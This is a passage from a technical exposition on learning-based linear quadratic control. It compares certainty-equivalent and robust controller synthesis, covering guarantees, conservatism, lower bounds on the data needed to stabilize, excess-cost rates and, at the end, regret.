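So far the guarantee compares the true cost with the cost on the estimated model. Theorem 4.1 of Dean and colleagues compares it with J*, the lowest achievable cost on the true system. Let K* be the optimal controller there, let g be the H-infinity norm of its closed loop from disturbance to state, and let

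ζ = (ε_A + ε_B‖K*‖) g.

If ζ ≤ 1/5 and the designer sets α = 1/2, the robust controller satisfies

(√J − √J*) / √J* ≤ 5ζ.

The average cost satisfies J ≤ (1 + 5ζ)²J*, so for small errors the relative excess cost is at most about 10ζ. At the limit ζ = 1/5, the theorem still guarantees stability but allows a cost up to four times the optimum.

The proof uses K* as a benchmark, even though the designer doesn't know it. Moving K* from the true system to the estimated model changes the root cost by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ζ), by the small-gain argument with the two systems swapped. K* also satisfies the constraint of the program, with γ₀ = √2ζ/(1 − ζ), as long as ζ is below about 0.41. The program minimizes its bound, so the bound for the controller it returns can be no higher than the bound for K*. Together these facts give

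√J ≤ √J* / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − ζ)) = √J* / (1 − (1 + √2)ζ),

which is at most (1 + 5ζ)√J* when ζ ≤ 1/5.

The proof accounts for the model error twice, once when moving K* from the true system to the estimate and once when moving the new controller back. Each step loosens the bound by an amount proportional to the error. The proof does not use the flatness of the cost at K*, which gave certainty equivalence its quadratic rate. The linear bound is therefore an upper limit on the loss and doesn't establish that the robust controller loses that much.

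In exchange, the theorem applies to much larger errors. In the one-dimensional example, g is 1.618 and K* is −0.618, so the condition ζ ≤ 1/5 allows A and B each to be off by as much as 0.076. That is about 45 times the 0.0017 that Simchowitz and Foster's theorem allows for certainty equivalence. A designer can't check the condition directly because it involves the true system, but they can check whether the program has a solution.

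The theorem holds no matter how the designer obtained the estimates. When they come from the least-squares procedure, whose error falls as 1/√N, the bound on the relative excess cost falls at the same rate. The constant in the bound depends on how hard the system is to identify and to control. Sluggish systems are harder to identify, while unstable ones tend to have a large g and ‖K*‖. Dean and colleagues point out that the bound is therefore best for systems between these extremes.

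### Where the conservatism comes from

This method guards partly against models that the data have already ruled out. Suppose a one-dimensional system has been running under u = −0.6x with only small test inputs added. The data then determine A − 0.6B precisely but give little information about A and B separately. Errors of 0.3 in A and 0.5 in B would fit the data well and be harmless under this controller, because 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0. With separate norm bounds of 0.3 and 0.5, the test must also allow for errors of opposite sign, whose combined effect is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6.

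In *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control*, Umenberger and Schön (2019) bound the model errors more tightly in directions that the data cover well. They collect the errors in a matrix X = [Â − A, B̂ − B]ᵀ and use the set XᵀDX ≤ I, where D is built from the recorded states and inputs and is large in those directions. This set is still somewhat too large. In *Robust exploration in linear quadratic reinforcement learning*, Umenberger, Schön and colleagues (2019) show that it contains the usual confidence ellipsoid, and they accept the extra models to keep the problem convex.

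The small-gain test makes the guarantee more conservative because it uses only the size of the error. Dean and colleagues note that their analysis does not use the fact that A − Â is a linear map, or that it is the same at every time step. Consider a one-state system with a known B and a controller whose response to a unit disturbance is 1, 0, −0.5 and then zero. The H-infinity norm of this response is 1.5, so the test guarantees stability only for errors in A below 1/1.5, or 0.67. Yet the loop remains stable for constant errors up to 1.15. The test is stricter because it must also cover errors that act with a delay. If the error added −0.67 times the previous state instead of a multiple of the current one, the state would oscillate forever. Dean and colleagues suggest tightening the test with integral quadratic constraints, which can use such additional facts about the error.

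The step from stability to cost is even more conservative. Random noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, but dividing by (1 − γ)² assumes that the model error amplifies every frequency as much as it amplifies the worst one. In the table above, the guaranteed cost of the chosen controller is 2.73σ², while its actual worst cost is 1.79σ². This step accounts for the whole gap, because in that example the interval is the exact uncertainty set and the small-gain test is exact.

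Umenberger and colleagues bound the worst-case cost in another way. They look for a single matrix W that satisfies

W ⪰ (A + BK)W(A + BK)ᵀ + σ²I

for every model in the set, where ⪰ means that the difference has no negative eigenvalues. Such a W is at least as large as the long-run covariance of the state under each model, so the cost computed from W is an upper bound for all of them. With one state and a known B, the bound equals the true worst case, and the method returns the exact design with K = −0.703. With more states it can be too high, because different models may amplify noise in different directions and one W has to cover them all.

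### Bounding performance or enforcing only stability

The factor 1/(1 − γ) in the objective makes the design favor quick damping even when stability is not in doubt. Dean and colleagues also tried a simpler design that fixes γ at 0.999 and minimizes the cost on the estimated model subject to H ≤ γ. This stability-only design performed much better in their experiments, though they could not prove a performance theorem for it. Umenberger and Schön based their method on the same idea but replaced the norm bounds with their data-shaped set.

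The stability-only design guarantees less. If the solution is at the limit of H = 0.999, the bound on the controller's true cost is a million times its cost on the estimated model. The controller is guaranteed to stabilize the true system if the error bounds are correct, but the cost bound is too loose to be a useful guide to its performance.

When the error bounds are small enough, the stability-only design returns exactly the certainty-equivalent controller. That controller has the lowest cost on the estimated model, so if it satisfies H ≤ γ, it also solves the constrained problem. H shrinks in proportion to the error bounds, so the certainty-equivalent controller satisfies the constraint after a finite amount of data. In the one-dimensional example with Â = 0.9, this happens once ε_A falls below about 0.64.

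The design that bounds performance generally differs from the certainty-equivalent controller for any nonzero error bound. Near that controller, the cost on the estimated model is flat, so damping the closed loop slightly more barely raises the cost but immediately lowers the factor 1/(1 − γ). This design moves K from −0.538 to −0.766 when ε_A = 0.2, and to −0.563 when ε_A = 0.02. The stability-only design returns −0.538 in both cases.

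## When data are scarce: the plug-in controller can fail to stabilize

In the one-dimensional example used so far, the penalty on inputs is small, so the optimal controller damps disturbances strongly and the plug-in controller can tolerate large estimation errors. A large penalty removes most of that tolerance. Fujinami and colleagues use a system with A = 1.05, B = 1, Q = 1 and R = 1000, where the designer knows B but has to estimate A. Without control, deviations grow by 5% per step. The optimal controller, with K = −0.106, does little more than cancel this growth, so 94% of a deviation remains after each step. With noise of variance 1, the average cost is 112.4.

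### An estimate that is 4% too low

Suppose the designer computes the optimal controller for a different value of A and runs it on this system. The predicted cost below is the cost the Riccati equation gives for that value.

| A used in the design | K | Closed loop on the true system | Predicted cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | −0.042 | 1.008 | 43.9 | infinite |
| 1.02 | −0.056 | 0.994 | 58.5 | 329 |
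| 1.03 | −0.072 | 0.978 | 75.2 | 142.0 |
| 1.04 | −0.089 | 0.961 | 93.3 | 116.8 |
| 1.045 | −0.097 | 0.953 | 102.8 | 113.3 |
| 1.05 | −0.106 | 0.944 | 112.4 | 112.4 |
| 1.06 | −0.124 | 0.926 | 132.2 | 114.8 |
| 1.10 | −0.195 | 0.855 | 215.6 | 145.2 |
| 1.20 | −0.369 | 0.681 | 443 | 255 |
| 1.80 | −1.245 | −0.195 | 2,241 | 1,611 |

Estimates of 1.045 and 1.04 raise the cost by 0.8% and 3.9%, roughly as the quadratic rule predicts. An estimate of 1.02 nearly triples the cost, and any estimate below about 1.016 makes it infinite.

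With an estimate of 1.01, the controller is too weak to cancel the 5% growth, and deviations still grow by about 0.75% per step. At that rate they take 92 steps to double, so a short trial run may not reveal the problem. The design calculation doesn't reveal it either, since it predicts a cost of 43.9, far below what any controller can achieve on the true system.

Overestimating A does much less harm than underestimating it. An estimate that is 0.03 too high raises the cost by 14%, compared with 193% for one that is 0.03 too low. An overestimate makes the controller stronger than necessary, which wastes input but keeps the loop stable. Certainty equivalence ignores this asymmetry because it treats the estimate as exact.

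If the estimate is normally distributed around 1.05 with a standard error of 0.05, about 25% of datasets produce a plug-in controller that fails to stabilize the system. That share falls to 8% with four times as much data and to 0.3% with sixteen times as much. Because it never reaches zero, the cost averaged over all possible datasets is infinite at every sample size, and a guarantee for the plug-in controller can hold only with high probability.

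### What caution costs

With an estimate of 1.01 and an error bound of 0.05, the designer's uncertainty set runs from 0.96 to 1.06. The controller with the lowest worst-case cost on this set is the optimal controller for 1.06, the top of the interval. Its cost on the true system is 114.8, which is 2.2% above the optimum, while the plug-in controller's cost is infinite. The criterion that Fujinami and colleagues analyze, minimizing the worst-case excess cost, gives a slightly weaker controller with K = −0.088 and a cost of 117.

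The method of Dean and colleagues, which minimizes an upper bound on the worst case, is more conservative. Restricted to fixed gains, it gives K = −0.170 and a cost of 132.5. Their stability-only variant gives K = −0.060 and a cost of 230. That variant uses only as much gain as the stability constraint requires, and the true system here lies close to the edge of the set, so the loop is barely stable. Enforcing stability alone can therefore lead to a higher cost than minimizing the bound.

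If the interval is much wider, running from 0.3 to 1.8, the optimal controller for 1.8 stabilizes every model in it, but its cost on the true system is 1,611, more than 14 times the optimum of 112.4. This controller isn't quite the best robust choice, because its worst case is now at the bottom of the interval. The design that minimizes the worst-case cost has K = −1.05 and a cost of about 1,104 on the true system. Minimizing the worst-case excess cost instead lowers this to about 871, still nearly eight times the optimum. If the interval is wider than 2, no fixed gain stabilizes every model, because A + K must lie between −1 and 1 for every A in the interval.

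The increase in control cost from robust synthesis therefore depends mostly on the width of the uncertainty set. If the set is narrow and contains the true system, robust synthesis ensures stability and raises the control cost by only a few percent. Scarce data produce wide sets, and a very wide set also gives stability but may raise the control cost so much that the controller is useless in practice. Robust synthesis helps most between these extremes, where the data are too few for the plug-in controller to be reliable but sufficient to rule out systems that would need much stronger control.

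### Robust stabilizability and burn-in

Fujinami and colleagues turn this into a theorem by measuring how far apart the plausible models can be while one cautious plug-in controller still stabilizes them all. They call a set of models *M-robustly stabilizable* if the optimal controller for some model in the set keeps the norm of the state's long-run covariance below M on every model in the set. A system is *(M, r)-robustly stabilizable* if every subset of the ball of radius r around it is M-robustly stabilizable.

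This definition requires a controller that stabilizes the whole set and is also optimal for one member of the set. The proof uses this to bound the robust controller's worst-case excess cost. The robust controller minimizes that quantity, so its worst case can be no higher than the cautious plug-in controller's, which is finite by the definition.

In the example, r can be as large as 0.75. For any set of values between 0.3 and 1.8, the optimal controller for the largest value keeps the closed loop below 0.97 in absolute value for every value in the set, and M = 20 is enough. The general perturbation bound of Simchowitz and Foster, in the form 1/(256‖P‖⁵), guarantees only r = 2 × 10⁻¹³ for the same system.

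The difference matters because r enters the burn-in. Let d be the number of unknown parameters, and let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information from one experiment. Apart from terms common to both designs, the theorems require N to be at least a constant times

certainty equivalence: ‖P‖¹⁰ (d + log(2/δ)) / λ

robust control: max(‖P‖⁴, 1/r²) (d + log(2/δ)) / λ.

Both sample-size requirements follow from the 1/√N rate of the estimation error, which makes the required N scale as the inverse square of the allowed error. The proof for certainty equivalence needs an error below a constant over ‖P‖⁵, so it requires N to scale as ‖P‖¹⁰. For robust control, the diameter of the uncertainty set must be below a constant over ‖P‖², so that the Riccati solution changes little across the set, and it must also be below r. These two conditions give the terms ‖P‖⁴ and 1/r².

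Since r is at least 1/(256‖P‖⁵), 1/r² is at most a constant times ‖P‖¹⁰. In the worst case, robust control therefore scales the same way as certainty equivalence. In the example, however, ‖P‖¹⁰ is about 3 × 10²⁰, ‖P‖⁴ is about 1.6 × 10⁸, and 1/r² is only 1.8.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the one for certainty equivalence is far stricter than necessary here. Its proof covers errors up to 2 × 10⁻¹³, yet the plug-in controller tolerates an underestimate of 0.034, more than 100 billion times larger. The guarantee also depends on the choice of robust method. The performance theorem of Dean and colleagues allows errors up to 0.011 in this example, while the theorem of Fujinami and colleagues assumes an exact solution of the robust problem, which practical methods only approximate.

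### How the designs performed in simulation

Dean and colleagues tested both designs on a system with three states in a row. Without input, each state grows by 1% per step and gains 1% of the value of each neighboring state, so A has 1.01 on its diagonal, 0.01 directly beside it and zeros elsewhere. Each state has its own input, so B is the identity matrix. R is also the identity, and Q is 0.001 times the identity. Systems like this arise when many agents must agree on an average.

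Its costs make it similar to the one-dimensional example, since R is again 1,000 times Q. Because A is symmetric and the other matrices are multiples of the identity, the problem splits into three independent one-dimensional problems with A equal to 1.024, 1.010 and 0.996. In each, the optimal controller leaves between 96% and 97% of a deviation after every step. In the most unstable direction, an underestimate of about 0.03 is enough for the plug-in controller to fail.

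They simulated 100 identification experiments, each with a varying number of six-step rollouts (separate runs of the system). The test inputs and the noise both had variance 1. They estimated the error bounds with 95% confidence from 2,000 bootstrap samples, and the bounds were about twice the true errors. To separate the effect of loose bounds from that of the design method, they also ran the robust designs with the true errors.

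After 60 rollouts, the certainty-equivalent controller stabilized the true system in roughly 80 of the 100 trials. Even with 360 recorded transitions to estimate 18 parameters, the standard error of each entry of Â is about 0.02, comparable to the error that destabilizes the loop. Whether data are scarce therefore depends on the optimal controller's stability margin as well as the number of parameters.

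The plug-in calculation does not detect these failures, whereas the robust program has no solution when the error bounds are too large. Dean and colleagues point out that the designer can still test a finished plug-in controller, for example with the small-gain condition.

When the plug-in controller stabilized the system, it often had a lower cost than the robust ones. This comparison favors it somewhat because it leaves out the datasets with the most harmful errors. With few rollouts, failures dominate the results because Dean and colleagues assign infinite cost to any trial in which a method finds no stabilizing controller. With many rollouts, failures are rare, and the remaining difference is the extra cost of the robust controllers' more cautious design.

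Part of that extra cost came from the particular robust method. The stability-only variant performed nearly ten times better than the version that optimizes the bound on performance, the opposite of the result in the one-dimensional example with an error bound of 0.05. A likely explanation is that the true system rarely sits near the edge of a set built from separate norm bounds, so the constraint makes the design use more gain than the true system needs, and the loop has some margin left. The looseness of the error bounds mattered less, because replacing the true errors with the bootstrap bounds raised the cost only modestly.

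Dean and colleagues saw similar results when they fixed the number of rollouts at six and varied their length. *On Stochastic Continuous-Time Linear System Identification for Adaptive Stabilization* (2026), a simulation study of continuous-time systems, also reports that fewer, longer experiments can work about as well as more, shorter ones.

Fujinami and colleagues later repeated the three-state test with 500 random seeds and their own version of robust control. The robust controller stabilized the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence did, which agrees with the order of the burn-in terms. Both studies used a single linear system chosen to be delicate, so the 80% figure does not show how often plug-in designs fail in general.

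### Systems that neither design can stabilize from little data

For some systems, caution doesn't help either. Take two states, with

A = [[1, α], [0, 0]] and B = [0, 1]ᵀ.

The input affects the first state only through the second, via the coupling α. Under u = k₁x₁ + k₂x₂, the characteristic polynomial of the closed loop is (z − 1)(z − k₂) − αk₁. Its value at z = 1 is −αk₁, which must be positive if all the roots lie inside the unit circle. So k₁ must have the opposite sign to α, and no fixed gain can stabilize both a system with a positive α and one with a negative α. If α is very close to zero, a designer may need a very large amount of data to learn its sign.

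*Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* extends this to a chain of n states. The input enters at one end and passes through a series of links, each multiplying it by μ < 1, before it affects the one state that needs control. Two versions of the system differ only in the sign of the last link. By the time an input arrives there, it has shrunk by a factor of μⁿ⁻¹, so it is hard to tell which way it pushes.

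The theorem holds for every learning algorithm and every choice of test inputs with average energy at most σᵤ². To stabilize both versions with probability at least 1 − δ, an algorithm needs

Nσᵤ² ≥ ½ (1/μ)^(2n−2) ((1 − μ)/μ)² log(1/(3δ)),

where N is the number of recorded steps and the noise has unit variance. With μ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this is about 250,000 for 10 states and 2.6 × 10¹¹ for 20. Every additional state multiplies it by four.

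In general, the exponent depends on the controllability index, the number of steps that inputs need before they can influence every direction of the state. A system with many states but a small index can still be easy to learn. The paper also proves that combining random test inputs, least squares and the robust design of Dean and colleagues succeeds with an amount of data at most exponential in this index. This upper bound for robust synthesis has the same exponential form as the lower bound, though the exponents differ.

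For this pair, robust synthesis has no solution as long as the uncertainty set contains both signs. Certainty equivalence always produces a controller, but with little data its sign is correct with probability close to one half.

The example adds noise only to the first state, and one could object that this is artificial. Noise in every state would travel along the links and help to reveal them. The 2022 paper leaves that case open, and *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) settles it. It uses a similar chain with noise in every state, an unstable first state that grows by a factor r > 1 per step, and links of strength v < (r − 1)/2. Its two systems differ only in one entry of B, the direct effect of the input on the first state, which is 0 in one system and m in the other.

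A fixed gain can stabilize both only if

m < (2v/(r − 1))ⁿ,

and this limit shrinks exponentially with the number of states. Zeng and colleagues set m to twice the limit, so that no fixed gain works for both. The data from the two systems then look almost the same, and telling them apart well enough to choose a gain takes at least

N = (σ²/(2σᵤ²)) ((r − 1)/(2v))²ⁿ log(1/(3δ))

steps. For r = 3 and v = 0.5, each additional state again multiplies the requirement by four.

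The unknown entry is no harder to estimate than in an ordinary regression, and its error falls as 1/√N, but the accuracy needed for stabilization becomes exponentially stricter as the number of states grows. Zeng and colleagues also note that the entries of the stabilizing gains grow exponentially with the number of states, so a tiny error in B has a large effect on the closed loop.

To test certainty equivalence, they made the estimation problem as easy as possible. The designer knows everything except that one entry, and the test inputs are strong, with variance 32 against a noise variance of 0.005, so a single step gives an estimate of the entry with a standard error of about 0.0125. They ran 200 simulations for each number of states. The number of steps needed for 90% of the controllers to stabilize the system grew exponentially with the number of states.

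For robust control, the largest m at which a standard convex test could find one gain for both systems fell exponentially. The test is sufficient but not necessary, so it may miss some gains that work, but the theorem shows that with fixed gains the decline is at least exponential. Robust synthesis therefore returns no controller until the uncertainty set is exponentially narrow.

The restriction to fixed gains matters because a controller that remembers past states can sometimes stabilize several systems at once when no fixed gain can. Memory gives no such advantage for a single known system. *Benefits of Linear Dynamic State Feedback in Co-stabilization* (Zeng, Ozay and Sznaier, 2026) starts with two unstable one-dimensional systems that have the same B. A fixed gain can stabilize both only if their values of A differ by less than 2. If the controller also uses the previous state, the limit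 rises to 4, and any difference can be handled with enough memory.

With memory, a single controller can also stabilize both systems in the 2023 pair. But memory doesn't help when the sign of the input's effect is unknown. They prove that when the first state is unstable, no linear controller, however much memory it has, can stabilize both members of a sign-flipped pair like the one from 2022. Memory also doesn't help robust methods that certify all models with one shared matrix, such as Umenberger and colleagues' method. The dynamic version of Dean and colleagues' method produces controllers with memory, but its small-gain test has its own limits.

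It is still unclear how much memory could reduce the amount of data needed. In simulations with two to five state variables, the difference between the two systems that a controller using the last three states could tolerate still shrank exponentially as the number of state variables grew. However, those simulations used link strengths outside the range that the theorem covers. How the required memory grows with the difference between two systems also remains an open problem.

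## When data are plentiful: how much robustness costs

With enough data, both designs stabilize the true system in nearly every trial. For any given system, no learning method can make excess cost fall faster than 1/N, where N is the amount of data, and certainty equivalence achieves this rate. The oldest bound for robust synthesis falls only as 1/√N, but there are good reasons to think the slower rate is a limitation of the proof rather than the controller.

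### The best achievable excess cost

A small estimation error has an excess cost of about ½(θ̂ − θ)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ), where H is the cost Hessian. After N experiments, the covariance of the least-squares error is close to FI⁻¹/N, where FI is the Fisher information of one experiment. Averaging the excess cost over errors with this covariance gives

expected excess cost ≈ tr(H FI⁻¹) / (2N).

(This leaves out the rare datasets whose plug-in controller fails to stabilize the system, which would make the average infinite.)

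If H and FI have the same principal directions, the trace is a sum with one term per direction. Each term is the control cost of an error in that direction divided by the information about it. A term is therefore large only if errors in its direction raise the control cost a lot relative to how well the experiments measure that direction. A parameter that has no effect on the optimal controller contributes nothing, however poorly the designer knows it.

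In the one-dimensional example with A = B = Q = R = 1, an error in B that is three times the error in A is harmless, so for small errors only the combination A − B/3 matters. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and the designer, who knows neither A nor B, runs the system for T steps under u = kx plus random test inputs of variance s². For large T, the expected excess cost is about

2.1 ((k + 1/3)²/s² + 1/v) / T,

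where v is the long-run variance of the state. Weak test inputs keep the data close to the line u = kx, and such data determine A + kB accurately but not A and B separately. With k = −1/3, that is exactly the combination that matters, and for s² = 0.01 the expected excess cost is 1.2/T. Experimenting with the optimal gain of −0.618 gives 18.9/T, because the data then determine A − 0.618B instead. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, which has a similar bound for partially observed systems, notes that experiments need to be informative only in directions where the Hessian is not zero.

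Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved that no other way of turning the data into a controller does substantially better than certainty equivalence. They consider one run of T steps on a system that is stable without control. Γ is the average of the products of states and inputs during the run, arranged so that σ²Γ⁻¹/T takes the place of FI⁻¹/N.

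A lower bound of this kind has to rule out lucky guesses. A designer who ignores the data and always uses the controller that is optimal for one particular system has no excess cost if that happens to be the true one. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore judge a method by its highest expected excess cost over a small ball of systems around the true one. The radius of the ball shrinks like T^(−5/12), so the result describes this system and not some distant worst case. But the radius shrinks more slowly than the estimation error, which falls like T^(−1/2), so a method still has to use the data to do well on the whole ball. Every method then has an expected excess cost somewhere in the ball of at least

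(σ²/3) tr(HΓ⁻¹) / T,

minus a correction of order T^(−5/4). The factor of 1/3 is not far below the 1/2 in the approximation above.

The proof derives a limit on control from a limit on estimation. One can convert a controller with a small excess cost into an estimate of θ that is accurate in the directions that H weights heavily, so a method that controlled the system too well would estimate those directions more accurately than the data allow. Wagenmaker and colleagues calculate the estimation limit with a Bayesian argument that covers biased estimators, so the lower bound also applies to robust synthesis, which deliberately biases the controller toward caution.

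For certainty equivalence, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the excess cost is at most a constant times

σ² log(n/δ) tr(HΓ⁻¹) / T,

plus a term of order T^(−3/2). The two bounds match up to a constant and a logarithm. For LQR, though, the extra term contains a factor of n⁵, so in a large system it may take a very long experiment before the 1/T term dominates the bound.

H depends on the control task and Γ on the experiment, so a designer can also reduce the trace by choosing better test inputs. In one example, n identical states are equally easy to excite, but the cost puts extra weight on one of them. The leading term of the excess cost does not grow with n if the designer concentrates on what matters for that state. It grows like n if the experiment aims to estimate all the parameters accurately, and like n² with the best Gaussian test inputs.

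*The Fundamental Limitations of Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators* gives a related lower bound for N experiments of T steps. The bound also covers unstable systems if the experimenter already has a stabilizing controller. The proof replaces the worst system in a small neighborhood with an average over the neighborhood and then applies the Van Trees inequality, a Bayesian limit on the accuracy of any estimator. The bound is large if some change in the parameters is hard to detect but greatly changes the optimal gain.

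If P and the other measures of difficulty stay constant as the system grows, this lower bound is proportional to np/(NT). K has np entries, while the model has n(n + p) unknown entries. When there are no more inputs than states, certainty equivalence has an upper bound with the same dependence on n and p. For some other families of systems, the lower bound grows exponentially with the number of states.

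The constant in front of 1/N has no upper limit, even for systems with one state. For the system with A = 1 − c, B = c and Q = R = 1, the optimal gain stays near −0.41 as c approaches zero, but an error of δ in B changes the computed gain by about 0.29δ/c. The designer therefore has to know B more and more precisely to compute nearly the same gain, and the lower bound goes to infinity.

### Two rates for robust synthesis

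The 1/√N bound comes from the performance theorem of Dean and colleagues, who described lower bounds for control with an unknown model as an open question.

Fujinami and colleagues proved a rate of 1/N in 2025. Their robust controller minimizes the worst-case excess cost over the confidence ellipsoid. After burn-in, with probability at least 1 − δ, its excess cost on the true system is at most

64 (d + log(2/δ)) ‖H FI⁻¹‖ / N,

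plus a term of order N^(−3/2), where d is the number of unknown parameters. The two results do not contradict each other. Both are upper bounds, and they concern different controllers.

The rate is faster because the cost is flat at its minimum. The ellipsoid's width is of order 1/√N, so the plug-in controller is within order 1/√N of the optimal controller for each model in the set, and its excess cost on each model is at most of order 1/N. The robust controller does at least as well in the worst case, so the same bound applies to it on the true system if the set contains that system.

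This bound has d‖H FI⁻¹‖ where certainty equivalence has the trace of H FI⁻¹. Suppose a system has d = 12 unknown parameters, and H FI⁻¹ is diagonal with one entry of 10 and eleven entries of 0.1. The trace is 10 + 11 × 0.1 = 11.1, while d times the norm is 12 × 10 = 120. If length is measured in units of the standard error in each direction, a random error has, on average, only a twelfth of its squared length in the direction with the entry of 10. The ellipsoid has to be wide enough to contain errors of that total length, and the worst model in it has its whole error in that one direction, which gives the factor of 12.

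The two expressions are equal if all directions have the same weight, but that can't happen when every entry of A and B is unknown. The excess cost depends on the parameters only through K, which has np entries, so at most np of the n(n + p) directions have nonzero weight. The bound for robust control is therefore at least 1 + n/p times the trace. For the test system, which has three states and three inputs, it is at least twice the trace.

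Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that the gap is real because robust control is designed for the worst model in the set, but they have no lower bound to prove it. In their simulations, the robust controller converged more slowly than the alternatives. This supports the conjecture, but simulating one system can't establish a general rate.

There is also reason to doubt the conjecture for the exact criterion in their theorem. When the ellipsoid is small, its models' optimal controllers form a nearly symmetric set around the plug-in controller. A controller's excess cost on a model is close to a weighted squared distance from that model's optimal controller. The center of a symmetric set minimizes the maximum distance to its points, so the robust controller should be the plug-in controller plus a correction that vanishes faster than the estimation error. The leading term of its excess cost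 would then also be the trace.

The one-dimensional example with known B is consistent with this. For Â = 0.9, the plug-in gain is −0.538. Minimizing the worst-case excess cost gives −0.568 for an error bound of 0.2 and −0.545 for a bound of 0.1, so halving the bound reduces the correction by a factor of about four. This symmetry argument is informal, and it doesn't explain the slower convergence in the simulations, which may occur because practical methods only approximate the exact design.

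### Why a small penalty should cost only ε²

What about the 2017 method itself? It minimizes

√J(Â, B̂, K) / (1 − εh(K)),

where εh(K) is the small-gain quantity, written this way because it is proportional to the error bound ε. Minimizing this expression is the same as minimizing its logarithm. For small ε, that is approximately f(K) + εh(K), where f(K) is the logarithm of √J(Â, B̂, K). The method therefore adds a penalty of size ε to a function whose lowest point is the plug-in controller K̂.

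Near K̂, f rises by at least ½m‖K − K̂‖² for some m > 0. If the slope of h is at most ℓ, moving from K̂ to K can lower the penalty by at most εℓ‖K − K̂‖. At the new minimum the saving must be at least as large as the rise, so

‖K − K̂‖ ≤ 2εℓ/m.

The penalty moves the controller by order ε from K̂, which is itself within order ε of the true optimum K*, so the robust controller is also within order ε of K*. By the exact formula, the excess cost on the true system scales with the square of that distance, so it is of order ε², or 1/N.

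This argument is based on known formulas and is not a published theorem about the 2017 method. It assumes that the cost curves upward in every direction at K̂, which holds when R is positive definite and the noise reaches every state. It also assumes that the slope of h is bounded near K̂, ε is small enough to keep the minimizer in that region, and the error bound shrinks as fast as the actual error. The argument covers only fixed gains, whereas the full method searches over controllers with memory. The average cost of such a controller can change only slightly even when there is a large change at a single frequency, so a proof for controllers with memory would need more care.

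The one-dimensional example with known B shows the difference between the theorem and the controller. The true A is 1, each estimate of A is too low, and the error bound is twice the actual error. The last three columns are excess costs in units of σ².

| Estimate of A | Error bound | Certainty equivalence | 2017 method, fixed gains | Limit from the 2017 theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0215 | 0.0606 | does not apply |
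| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.0053 | 0.0198 | 3.68 |
| 0.975 | 0.05 | 0.0013 | 0.0058 | 1.57 |
| 0.9875 | 0.025 | 0.0003 | 0.0016 | 0.72 |

Each time the error halves, the theorem's bound falls by a little more than half. The method's actual excess cost falls by factors of 3.1, 3.4 and 3.6 in successive halvings, approaching the factor of four expected from the ε² argument.

The method's excess cost still exceeds that of certainty equivalence by a constant factor, which depends on what the robust design minimizes. Suppose the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the error bound is two standard errors. In the limit of small errors, the 2017 method's average excess cost in this example is about 12 times that of certainty equivalence. The factor is 5 for the design that minimizes the exact worst-case cost and 1 for the design that minimizes the worst-case excess cost. It is also 1 for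 the stability-only variant, which returns the plug-in controller when errors are small enough.

A factor of 12 means that the designer needs 12 times as much data to reach the same excess cost. But the excess is already small at this stage. In the last row of the table, the 2017 method's cost is 0.1% above the optimum.

### Can robustness improve performance?

Of that factor of 12, 1 comes from the estimation error and 11 from the deliberate shift toward caution. A better-chosen shift that offsets the estimation error could improve on certainty equivalence by at most a constant or logarithmic factor, because the lower bound of Wagenmaker and colleagues rules out a faster rate.

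Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, showed that in a broad class of smooth problems even the constant can't improve. The setting is a decision based on n independent observations. Empirical optimization picks the decision that would be best if the observed data were the whole truth, much as certainty equivalence does with a fitted model. A robust or regularized variant shifts this decision by roughly λk, where k is a fixed direction and λ goes to zero as n grows. If e is the error of the unshifted decision and M the curvature of the cost, the excess cost of the variant is approximately

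½eᵀMe + ½λ²kᵀMk + λkᵀMe.

The first term is the excess cost of empirical optimization, and e is of order 1/√n. If λ shrinks faster than 1/√n, the other two terms are negligible and the variant makes no difference. If λ shrinks more slowly, the second term dominates and the variant is worse. If λ is proportional to 1/√n, all three terms are of order 1/n. The second term is then a fixed loss. The third averages to zero, even among datasets with the same value of the first term, so it only makes the result more variable.

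To leading order, the variant therefore has a higher average excess cost and is also worse for anyone who dislikes variable losses. Lam applies this result to several kinds of distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the worst-case expected cost over a set of probability distributions. The result also covers designs that plug a parameter estimate into the cost and add a penalty.

The theorem's examples do not include LQR. Running N independent experiments and then computing a plug-in design looks much like the version with a parameter estimate, but someone would have to check the theorem's conditions for a cost that becomes infinite when the controller fails to stabilize the system. The theorem also excludes shifts with kᵀMk = 0. If the symmetry argument is right, this rules out the design that minimizes worst-case excess cost, because its shift is too small to matter at this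 order.

Lam lists cases where other methods can beat empirical optimization, including small samples and problems with many parameters relative to the data. In some problems without a smooth cost, the excess cost of empirical optimization shrinks only as 1/√n, while that of a robust variant shrinks as 1/n, the reverse of the ranking the 2017 bound suggested for LQR. Even in smooth problems, slight regularization can reduce the average excess cost, but only by order 1/n², which is negligible when n is large.

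A robust design is still useful for providing an upper limit on the cost before anyone runs the controller. Lam points out that in high-stakes decisions a reliable limit may be worth having even if the decision performs no better.

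## Learning while controlling: exploration and regret

The comparison so far assumes that all experiments come before the design. Many systems have to keep running while the designer is still learning about them, so the cost of the experiments counts too. The usual measure is regret, the total cost over T steps minus what the optimal controller would cost on average over the same period:

Regret(T) = Σ (x(t)ᵀQx(t) + u(t)ᵀRu(t)) − T J*,

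where the sum runs from 1 to T and J* is the lowest achievable average cost. If the learner (the algorithm that updates the controller) settles on a controller that is not optimal, regret grows in proportion to T. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average cost approaches J*.

### From excess cost to regret

A common algorithm divides time into epochs, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of each epoch, the learner refits the model and computes a new controller K. During the epoch, it applies u = Kx plus random exploration noise. In this section, the exploration noise has variance σ² and the system's own noise has variance 1.

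Exploration noise raises the average cost of the optimal controller by σ² tr(R + BᵀPB), which is 2.618σ² in the one-dimensional example with A = B = Q = R = 1. Over T steps, the noise adds regret of order Tσ² but reduces the model error to about 1/(σ√T).

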